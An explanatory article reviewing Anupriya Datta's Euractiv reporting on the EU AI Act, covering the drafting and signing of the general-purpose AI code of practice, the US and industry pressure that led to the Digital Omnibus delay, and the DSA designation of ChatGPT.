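# Anupriya Datta's Euractiv reporting on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

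## Who is Anupriya Datta, and what does she cover?

Anupriya Datta is a journalist who covers technology policy for Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet that specialises in the European Union. She joined in January 2025, according to her own announcement. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, had been in force for five months, and officials, companies and campaigners were arguing over how to turn it into working rules. Datta reported on the code of practice for makers of large AI models, the pressure from companies and the US government to soften or delay the law, and the question of who would enforce it.

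Before she began covering the EU institutions, Datta was a technology adviser in the European Parliament. She holds a master's degree in law from Maastricht University in the Netherlands. Her profile page at CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, lists her subjects as "online platforms and competition issues", without mentioning AI. Most of her own posts from August to November 2025 also concern the EU's platform and competition laws. She covers the AI Act fairly regularly, but as a sideline.

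It is less certain that she still holds the post in December 2026. CERRE's profile uses the present tense but is undated. No announcement of a move has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that she stayed, because reporters in this field often change employers. Eliza Gkritsi wrote about the AI Act for Euractiv in 2024, and Delphi Economic Forum's *Eliza Gkritsi* lists her as a Politico reporter. Luca Bertuzzi, another former Euractiv journalist, described himself on his Bluesky profile as senior AI correspondent at MLex, a news service on legal risk. By August 2026 he had a byline on Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

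### The platform laws at the centre of her beat

Datta mainly covers two laws. One is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to online platforms and search engines. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) calls it the bloc's "landmark online safety regime". Companies that fail to remove illegal content risk fines. The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated such a service, its owner has four months to start meeting the extra obligations. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that these include assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks".

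The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, which it calls gatekeepers. It lists in advance what a gatekeeper must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper that runs a search engine may not rank its own services above those of rivals. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator has to prove that a dominant company abused its position, often years after the event.

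The DSA and the DMA weren't written with chatbots in mind, but they cover many of the companies that build large AI models, and the Commission has a central part in enforcing both. A reporter who follows Google and Meta through these laws will eventually run into the AI Act. The Commission made the overlap formal on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA.

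### The AI Act and its vocabulary

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as "the first-ever legal framework on AI". According to the newsletter summaries in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the proposal dates from April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in December 2023. The Council approved the law on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

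The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet.
- **High risk.** This covers systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers must put a system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they sell it.
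- **Transparency risk.** A chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content needs a label.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and the like carry no obligations.

Military and defence uses fall outside the law, as does research.

This scheme works well enough for a tool with a single, risky use, such as screening job applications, but badly for a model that can both draft contracts and debug software. Legislators therefore wrote separate rules for such models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The models behind ChatGPT are the obvious example. *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* quotes the Act's definition, which rests on generality and the "capability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks".

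Providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with exemptions for some open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

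Readers of Datta's platform and AI stories can easily confuse two meanings of "systemic risk", because the phrase means different things in the DSA and the AI Act. Under the DSA, it refers to problems that can arise when a service reaches tens of millions of people, such as the spread of illegal content or interference with elections. Under the AI Act, it refers to dangers from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company can face either set of duties or both.

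The Act states the GPAI duties in general terms and does not explain, for instance, what an adequate risk assessment looks like in practice. The code of practice, which the Commission received in final form on 10 July 2025, was meant to supply that detail. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) lists its three areas as transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most advanced systems. A provider that declines to sign the code must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

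The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees these GPAI models, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this split, in which a board supports the AI Office and member states name the bodies that monitor the market and assess conformity.

### The original timetable

Legislators spread the AI Act's obligations over three years, and much of Datta's 2025 reporting concerned an approaching deadline or a campaign to move one. The table gives the dates in the Act as adopted, drawing on Chambers and on King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note to clients.

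| Date | What the original Act set in motion |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable-risk practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models; rules on national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the GPAI duties for new models; most high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025; high-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |

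The duties for GPAI providers apply a year before the AI Office can enforce them. A company that released a new model in September 2025 had legal obligations from the first day, but the AI Office could not yet fine it for ignoring them. News stories often use "take effect" for either date, so a sentence about AI rules taking effect "in August" can refer to the duties or to the enforcement powers, depending on the year.

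The GPAI rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as first planned, and Euronews covered the event. The high-risk duties were also due to start then but did not, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed most of them to December 2027.

### Euractiv and its AI reporters

Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999. It divides its coverage into eight policy areas, including technology, and says that it covers EU policy "upstream of decisions" and "without taking sides". Reporting upstream means reporting on drafts, letters and plans before anyone has adopted them, so an AI Act story can be accurate when it is published and still describe something that never happens because the plan later changed. Comparing the story with the final text shows what became of the plan, but only sometimes shows whether the reporter got it right.

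Datta was also a latecomer to a subject that Euractiv already covered closely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a roughly fortnightly digest of AI Act news that usually names the reporter behind each story. The 2024 issues summarised by MyPodcastData credit Euractiv's work to other people:

- In July, Gkritsi and Théophane Hartmann reported that members of the European Parliament, uneasy about how the Commission was handling key tasks, were considering a group to monitor the law's implementation.
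- In August, Gkritsi reported on a letter from eleven technology industry associations. They objected to a six-week consultation on the code in the middle of summer and asked for at least two more weeks. The Commission extended the deadline to 18 September.
- In early September, Jacob Wulff Wold wrote about a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than $100 million of computing resources. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI, recommended that the EU take inspiration from it.
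- Wold also covered the opening session of the code's drafting on 30 September, which drew nearly 1,000 participants. Early results from almost 430 consultation responses already showed model providers at odds with other groups over data disclosure and risk assessment.

So Euractiv's coverage had shown the two sides of the later dispute over the code, with the providers on one side and most other participants on the other, months before Datta arrived. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025. Only the third draft and the final text came out during her time at the outlet.

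Datta was not the only Euractiv reporter covering the AI Act after she joined. In May 2026, when talks on delaying the high-risk rules were in trouble, The EU AI Act Newsletter credited Maximilian Henning of Euractiv with a story on the German chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose coalition partner did not share his wish to cut the EU's AI rules. "Euractiv reported" is therefore poor evidence that Datta reported a story, even in 2025 and 2026. Her byline establishes that she did, as does a post in which she presents the story as her own.

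No one has published a count of her AI Act stories, and any count would depend on what to include. A piece on ChatGPT and the DSA, for example, is about AI but not about the AI Act. Some of her stories also circulate mainly as a headline, a line in someone else's newsletter or a post of her own. These are enough to establish the subject and rough date, but they are a poor guide to who her sources were or how firmly they made their claims, which often matters most in reporting on unfinished EU decisions.

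## What did she report on how the code of practice was written and who signed it?

No article by Datta on the drafting or signing of the code has been found, although most of the drafting took place after she joined Euractiv. This includes all six main events: the third draft, the lawmakers' letter about it, the missed deadline, the final text, Meta's refusal to sign and the first list of signatories. She may well have covered some of them in subscriber-only articles or in short news items that are easy to miss. But without an article under her name, it is impossible to tell what she learned first or who told her. Fortune (2025) credits the Financial Times with breaking the news of the lawmakers' letter.

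The events themselves are well documented, and any story of hers would have to fit them.

### Four versions and a missed deadline

According to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025), the 13 experts who wrote the code worked in four groups, and Bengio chaired one of them. They published three drafts, collecting comments and rewriting after each, before producing the final text.

The schedule started slipping in the winter. Brussels had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates its release to 11 March. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs presented the draft as more streamlined and opened the last round of comments. The draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of them only for providers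 of the most powerful models, while the final version has 12. The drop is a poor measure of how strict the code is, because the drafters merged some commitments and cut others.

The drafters missed the AI Act's 2 May deadline for the code. Around that time, Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* gave June or July as the new target.

The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* notes. That left companies about three weeks to study the code and decide whether to sign before the GPAI duties began.

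### What the code asks of a provider

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the final text: three on transparency, five on copyright, and 32 in the safety and security chapter. That chapter is meant only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, so a small developer that signs the code commits to much less than OpenAI or Google does.

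The transparency chapter is mostly about documentation. A provider fills in a standard form for each model, covering its design and size, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Some of this information goes to companies that build products on the model, and the AI Office and national authorities can ask for the rest. The provider has to keep the form up to date and keep old versions for ten years. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

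The copyright chapter deals largely with crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for use as training data. EU law generally allows companies to mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A signatory promises that its crawlers will:

- obey machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone;
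- not get around paywalls and other technical barriers;
- skip websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers.

The signatory must also adopt a copyright policy, take steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for rightsholders' complaints.

The safety and security chapter starts with a framework, a standing document in which the company explains how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and reports the results to the AI Office. Four risks are always on the list:

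- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

By default, independent outside evaluators also have to examine the model. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The chapter also gives companies two days to file an initial report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and 15 days for one that seriously harms someone's health.

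The code requires a company to say in advance what risk it would accept, but mostly lets the company set the level. The AI Office can challenge that choice, so a lot depends on how closely it reads the reports.

### Too much or too little?

Technology companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. On the day the final text appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", IPWatchdog reported. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes the opening of his statement: "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Kaplan complained mainly that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope.

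There is some truth to this. The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law but doesn't mention a complaints contact, and it requires providers to evaluate the most powerful models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. But the Act's duties are so general that any usable guide would have to add details not in the law. A company that dislikes a particular measure can also stay out of the code, although it then has to persuade the AI Office that its own way of complying is good enough.

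Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act had the opposite complaint. In a letter on 25 March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, they argued that the third draft let the largest providers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. "[T]his was never the intention of the trilogue agreement," they wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), referring to the final negotiations between the Parliament and national governments. According to Fortune, they wanted providers to test for risks such as wide-scale discrimination and the spread of disinformation, and they suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration.

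The disagreement is about how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition covers harm to "fundamental rights" and to "society as a whole", which supports the lawmakers. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants or produce false news stories, so a drafter could reasonably conclude that these problems fall outside the definition.

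The final text gave the lawmakers part of what they wanted. A signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when it draws up its list of systemic risks. These are included only if the company finds that they qualify, whereas four other risks are always on the list.

Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a July letter in which members of the Parliament objected to last-minute removals and weaker risk assessment, and complained that no one had consulted them about the changes. But CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed the finished code as a timely and practical framework. A lawmaker could hold both positions, disliking the late changes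 but preferring this code to none because the duties were about to start.

### Who had the drafters' ear?

Campaign groups were more concerned about how the experts had written the text. On 30 April two organisations that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports their main accusation, that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code.

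According to Digital Watch, the investigation found that civil society groups and smaller participants could often respond in meetings only with emojis on an online platform, while model providers had their own workshops with the experts.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had already walked out of the consultations. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, quotes its complaint about "the exorbitant weight of industry" in them.

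In its announcement of the final text, the European Commission stresses how many people took part, listing small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations as contributors alongside the model providers. Virkkunen said that stakeholders had helped design the code, and she invited every provider to sign. This is a weak answer to the campaigners, who accepted that about 1,000 participants had been involved but complained that a few of them had much better access than the rest.

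Talking to the providers separately made practical sense because they know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. But the providers also had the most to gain from a weak text, and a few emojis from everyone else did little to offset their influence.

It is harder to show that the access changed the outcome. The third draft dropped some risks from the compulsory list, as industry wanted, but Meta and CCIA still disliked the final text, so the companies did not get everything they asked for. Tracing a particular change to a particular meeting would require the drafters' notes or a participant willing to talk. A reporter with good sources could have added a lot here, so a missing Datta story would matter most on this point.

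The Commission responded by endorsing the code. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the 10 July text still needed an assessment by the Commission and the member states. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the Act. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the controversy would continue as many countries moved away from hard regulation of AI, but said the EU's approach still had useful lessons for them.

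### Who signed, and what do they get for it?

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the company simultaneously warned of unintended consequences. Elon Musk's company xAI followed a day later, but only for the safety and security chapter. xAI called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

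The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August. It had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed.

Signing mainly makes it simpler for a company to show that it follows the law. Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) adds that a company that does not sign does not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

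But signing doesn't guarantee that a company is complying. Under the Act, only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none existed for GPAI models when the code came out. xAI signed only one chapter, so it still has to show by other adequate means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

The list has since shrunk from 28 full signatories, in an older copy of the European Commission's page on the code, to 21 in a later copy. xAI is still listed separately for the one chapter it signed. Eight names have gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, is new. The Commission gives no reason on the page. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, so perhaps some of them turned out not to provide GPAI models, but this is a guess.

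All the large companies on the first list remain signatories. Meta still has not signed, and neither have Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers whose open models are widely used. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach, because the departure of eight little-known firms matters much less than Meta's absence.

Meta did sign a separate code under the AI Act in July 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code helps companies meet the Act's transparency duties for content such as deepfakes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93* credits a Euractiv story on this code's first draft to Henning, not Datta. The story reported that the EU might adopt a common icon for labelling deepfakes.

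## What did she report on pressure to weaken or delay the rules?

Datta's confirmed stories on this subject cover pressure from the US government, mostly over the EU's platform laws. In her posts, she presents three stories as her work, all from the second half of 2025. She also reposted a fourth Euractiv story, but that isn't enough to show that she wrote it.

| Date | Story | Laws concerned | Hers? |
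|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "US trade deal doesn't touch EU tech laws, Brussels vows (again)" | EU tech laws in general, but the dispute was mainly over the DSA | Yes |
| September 2025 | "Virkkunen defends 'sovereign' DSA, DMA against MAGA attacks" | DSA and DMA | Yes |
| October 2025 | Exclusive interview with Henna Virkkunen | Uncertain: Virkkunen's job covers the AI Act as well as the platform laws | Yes |
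| November 2025 | "US tells EU to 'roll back' digital rules against US tech companies" | DSA and DMA | Unconfirmed |

Companies and national governments ran a separate campaign to delay the AI Act itself. No story about it has been found under Datta's byline, so the account below relies on other reporters.

### Washington and the platform laws

The Trump administration treated the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, as a trade problem. According to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025), the US Mission to the EU formally lobbied Brussels against adopting the code of practice, and Trump threatened tariffs over European rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission endorsed the code despite this pressure.

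The trade talks were more about the DSA and the DMA. The EU and the US struck a trade deal in Scotland in July 2025, then spent weeks arguing over the accompanying joint statement. Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the US wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the DSA. The Commission had already called that unacceptable, but it was under some pressure to settle because Trump was holding back an order to lower tariffs on European cars until the statement was ready.

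Euronews (2025) reported on 29 August that both sides promised in the final statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also repeated that it would not introduce network fees, which would make companies that send a lot of internet traffic, such as Netflix or Google, pay telecom operators to carry it.

Datta's August headline is accurate in a narrow sense. The Commission said that the deal left its tech laws unchanged, and eight months later it was still refusing to reopen them. She also attributed the claim to Brussels rather than making it herself, and her "(again)" suggests that the Commission had needed to repeat it. But the wording on trade barriers settled very little, because Washington regards the DSA and the DMA as such barriers and could sign the statement while still asking for changes.

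Datta's September story is easier to check. On 1 September Virkkunen posted on X a letter she had sent to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee. "The DSA and DMA are our sovereign legislations," she wrote in the post, quoted in LaPresse's *Digital, EU at US Congress* (2025). She added that the laws protected freedom of expression and did not discriminate, and that she would continue to enforce them. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation* describes the post as a response to recent attacks from the US. Datta's headline was accurate, including the word "sovereign". Virkkunen's promise covered the two platform laws, not the AI Act.

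The US pressed the EU again on 24 November, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, visited Brussels. He said in a television interview that if the EU rolled back its tech rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal". The US was charging a 50% tariff on imports of both metals from Europe. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, refused within hours. "The European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation," she said, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

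Euractiv covered Lutnick's visit, and Datta reposted its story. PYMNTS's *US Commerce Secretary Urges EU to Dial Back Digital Rules* (2025) summarises Euractiv's coverage without naming an author. In the summary, Lutnick objects that the DSA and the DMA fall mainly on American companies because they apply above certain numbers of users. He also suggests that looser rules could bring Europe up to $1 trillion a year in investment, but the summary gives no basis for this figure. The AI Act comes up only in passing, when Virkkunen tells Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, about the Digital Omnibus, which included a pause on the rules for high-risk systems.

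The EU was still resisting in April 2026, when its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, returned from Washington with a proposal for a "digital dialogue" but no change to any law. "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk," he told Euronews (2026).

The AI Act fared differently. Five days before Ribera declared the rulebook closed to negotiation, the Commission had itself proposed to amend the Act.

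### The campaign to stop the clock

At a meeting of EU ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Czechia proposed a two-year delay and Germany was open to an extension, while Spain warned against letting simplification become deregulation, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López Águeda, preferred to talk of "synchronizing our clocks", according to *The Washington Effect*, an article from CEPA, a US think tank on transatlantic policy.

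More than 40 European companies joined in at the start of July with an open letter asking for a two-year pause; Verdict counts 46 chief executives. The letter made it harder to dismiss the complaints as American lobbying. *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) reports that in September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, called the Act a "source of uncertainty" and backed a pause.

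The best argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's high-risk duties are broad: a company selling software that ranks job applicants, for instance, has to manage the software's risks and use suitable data, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what error rate is acceptable. European standards bodies were supposed to supply this detail. Without it, companies would have to guess, and some would guess wrong. Denmark took over the Council chair from Poland in July, and Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, as saying in October, "if they can't comply, what's the point?"

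Some governments were late too. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that several countries had yet to choose a lead regulator for the Act. This was a practical reason to wait, since companies there had no lead regulator to ask about the rules. It is a weaker reason in principle, because the governments that had missed their own deadline would help decide whether to postpone everyone else's.

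In July, more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, had said in a statement that reopening the Act or postponing its rules would undermine key accountability mechanisms, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Delay harms people who may never know that an AI system assessed them, such as applicants for jobs or loans. Until the high-risk duties start, the Act doesn't require the makers of those systems to meet its standards for data, testing and human oversight.

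*Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* (Foster, 2025), an article for the consultancy Kreab, also made a business case for keeping the dates. It argued that stability is one of the main benefits EU law offers companies and that a last-minute pause would damage it. A pause would also have given extra time to companies that had done nothing, after their competitors had already paid to hire compliance staff and redesign products.

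Another objection came later, once the delay was nearly certain. The Act's high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, so delaying them exempts more systems. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) warned that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an older system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, and systems for public authorities must eventually comply. But a hiring tool that a private company launches in 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could stay exempt for as long as anyone uses it.

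On balance, the missing standards justified some delay for high-risk systems, but not for the duties on GPAI models, where the code of practice was about to fill the same gap.

### How the Commission changed its position

Virkkunen left open the possibility of delay from the beginning. At the June meeting, according to Bertuzzi, she said standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect, and that she did not "rule out" postponing parts of the law. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, was firmer about the nearest date. "The August 2 deadline will stand and be enforced," CEPA quotes her as saying, though she added that officials were working on a simplification package for later deadlines.

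On 4 July, just after the companies' letter, a Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. This was correct for the GPAI duties, which began on schedule, but the Commission kept to that position on the high-risk duties for only about four and a half months.

In September there were signs of a change, but also further denials. *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 3 September that the Commission had put off deciding whether to propose a partial pause. The AI Board, which was due to discuss it on 18 September, would now meet on 24 October. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a Commission official told members of the Parliament on 22 September that there would be no "overall" moratorium. That wording still allowed a delay to one group of duties. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs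 standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Virkkunen said a day later that she opposed delaying the Act, but again stressed that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place. Neither condition looked likely to be met in time.

By 12 November Virkkunen was telling Euronews that the Commission planned "targeted amendments" to the Act, in an interview by Kroet (2025).

Datta's exclusive interview with Virkkunen came in October, between the last statement against delay and the announcement of amendments. If Virkkunen discussed the AI Act's timetable, her answer would help show when the position on delay changed. But she was also dealing with the DSA, the DMA and American complaints about both, so her being the interviewee isn't enough to count the interview as AI Act reporting.

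The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November. It proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other supporting measures, as *AI Act changes*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains. This followed the best argument for delay quite closely, which was that companies should get more time because the standards they needed to comply were late.

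Late standards and requests from European countries seem enough to explain most of the delay in the Omnibus, though American pressure probably helped the proposal win support. The US had been pressing the Commission for months, and Kroet lists the Trump administration alongside Big Tech among the Act's critics. The US Mission had also lobbied against the code for GPAI models. But the GPAI duties started and became enforceable on time, even though American companies build many of the leading models. The Omnibus mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which also affect European banks, employers and manufacturers. Poland, Czechia and Denmark had openly asked for a delay.

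### The talks of 2026

The Parliament and the Council both had to agree to the Omnibus before August 2026, or the original high-risk duties would start on schedule. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that included a delay, clear start dates and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of real people.

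Talks nevertheless broke down at the end of April over which laws should govern certain products, not over the delay itself. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted products such as machinery and medical devices to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. Several governments and the centre-left refused. Siemens, the German engineering company, said the reform had to stop "double regulation". Benifei, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, replied that a complete shift would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics". Both statements appear in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

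Euractiv's identifiable reporting on this stage was by Maximilian Henning. Besides the story on Merz and his coalition partner, he reported that Green politicians criticised the centre-right European People's Party for allying with parties further to the right, which they said was delaying the negotiations. Datta did not predict this dispute in her 2025 stories on American pressure. It was largely between European parties and governments over industrial products.

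For about a week, companies had to prepare for duties due to apply in August, which nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted to postpone. The negotiators then reached a deal on 7 May, as Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026) reports. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

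It sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The delay is 16 months.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. This is a year later than planned.

The companies that signed the July 2025 letter therefore got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but not the full two years, and no pause for GPAI models. The amendment also changed the AI Office's powers, among other things. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), advised companies to treat the amendment mainly as extra time to comply, not as a material relaxation of their duties. Virkkunen didn't want to reopen the law further. In June 2026 she said the law needed no update for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Axios' *5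 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

The final law dropped the Commission's idea of linking the start of the high-risk duties to the standards and set fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for delay in 2027.

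## What did she report on who enforces the rules?

Datta's two confirmed stories on enforcement are both about the DSA. One is about whether that law's strictest duties should apply to ChatGPT, and the other is about French President Emmanuel Macron's complaint that EU cases move too slowly. No known story under her byline covers the AI Office's staff, leadership or guidelines, so the account of that office below relies on official documents and other reporters.

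### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

Datta's story "Commission checking if ChatGPT falls under EU online governance rules" appeared on 22 October 2025. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), an academic article on the same question, credits it to her. That October, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September, above the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

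The Commission also had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, a platform where users share content with the public, or neither, so the figure alone wasn't enough. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, but it often answers from what its model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it uses search for 46% of queries.

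The legal scholar Joan Barata doubted that the search engine label fitted ChatGPT, since only some of its features resemble a search engine, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted a broader label. They argued that a chatbot meets the same need as a search engine even when it answers without searching the web, and that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, make it partly a platform. Their case is strongest for the search function, because the passage they cite from the AI Act's preamble treats chatbots as possible search engines only when they search the web.

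In February 2026 Virkkunen told members of the Parliament that the Commission aimed to decide by the end of March whether to designate ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. The decision came on 31 August, and by then OpenAI was reporting about 159 million monthly search users. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

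OpenAI must now:

- assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses through illegal content and to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security;
- submit to independent audits;
- share data with regulators and approved researchers;
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it carries.

The last duty matters because OpenAI had announced only weeks earlier that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

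The Commission expects OpenAI to comply by January 2027. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, gives the deadline as the end of November, but four months from 31 August is the end of December, so the Commission's date is correct.

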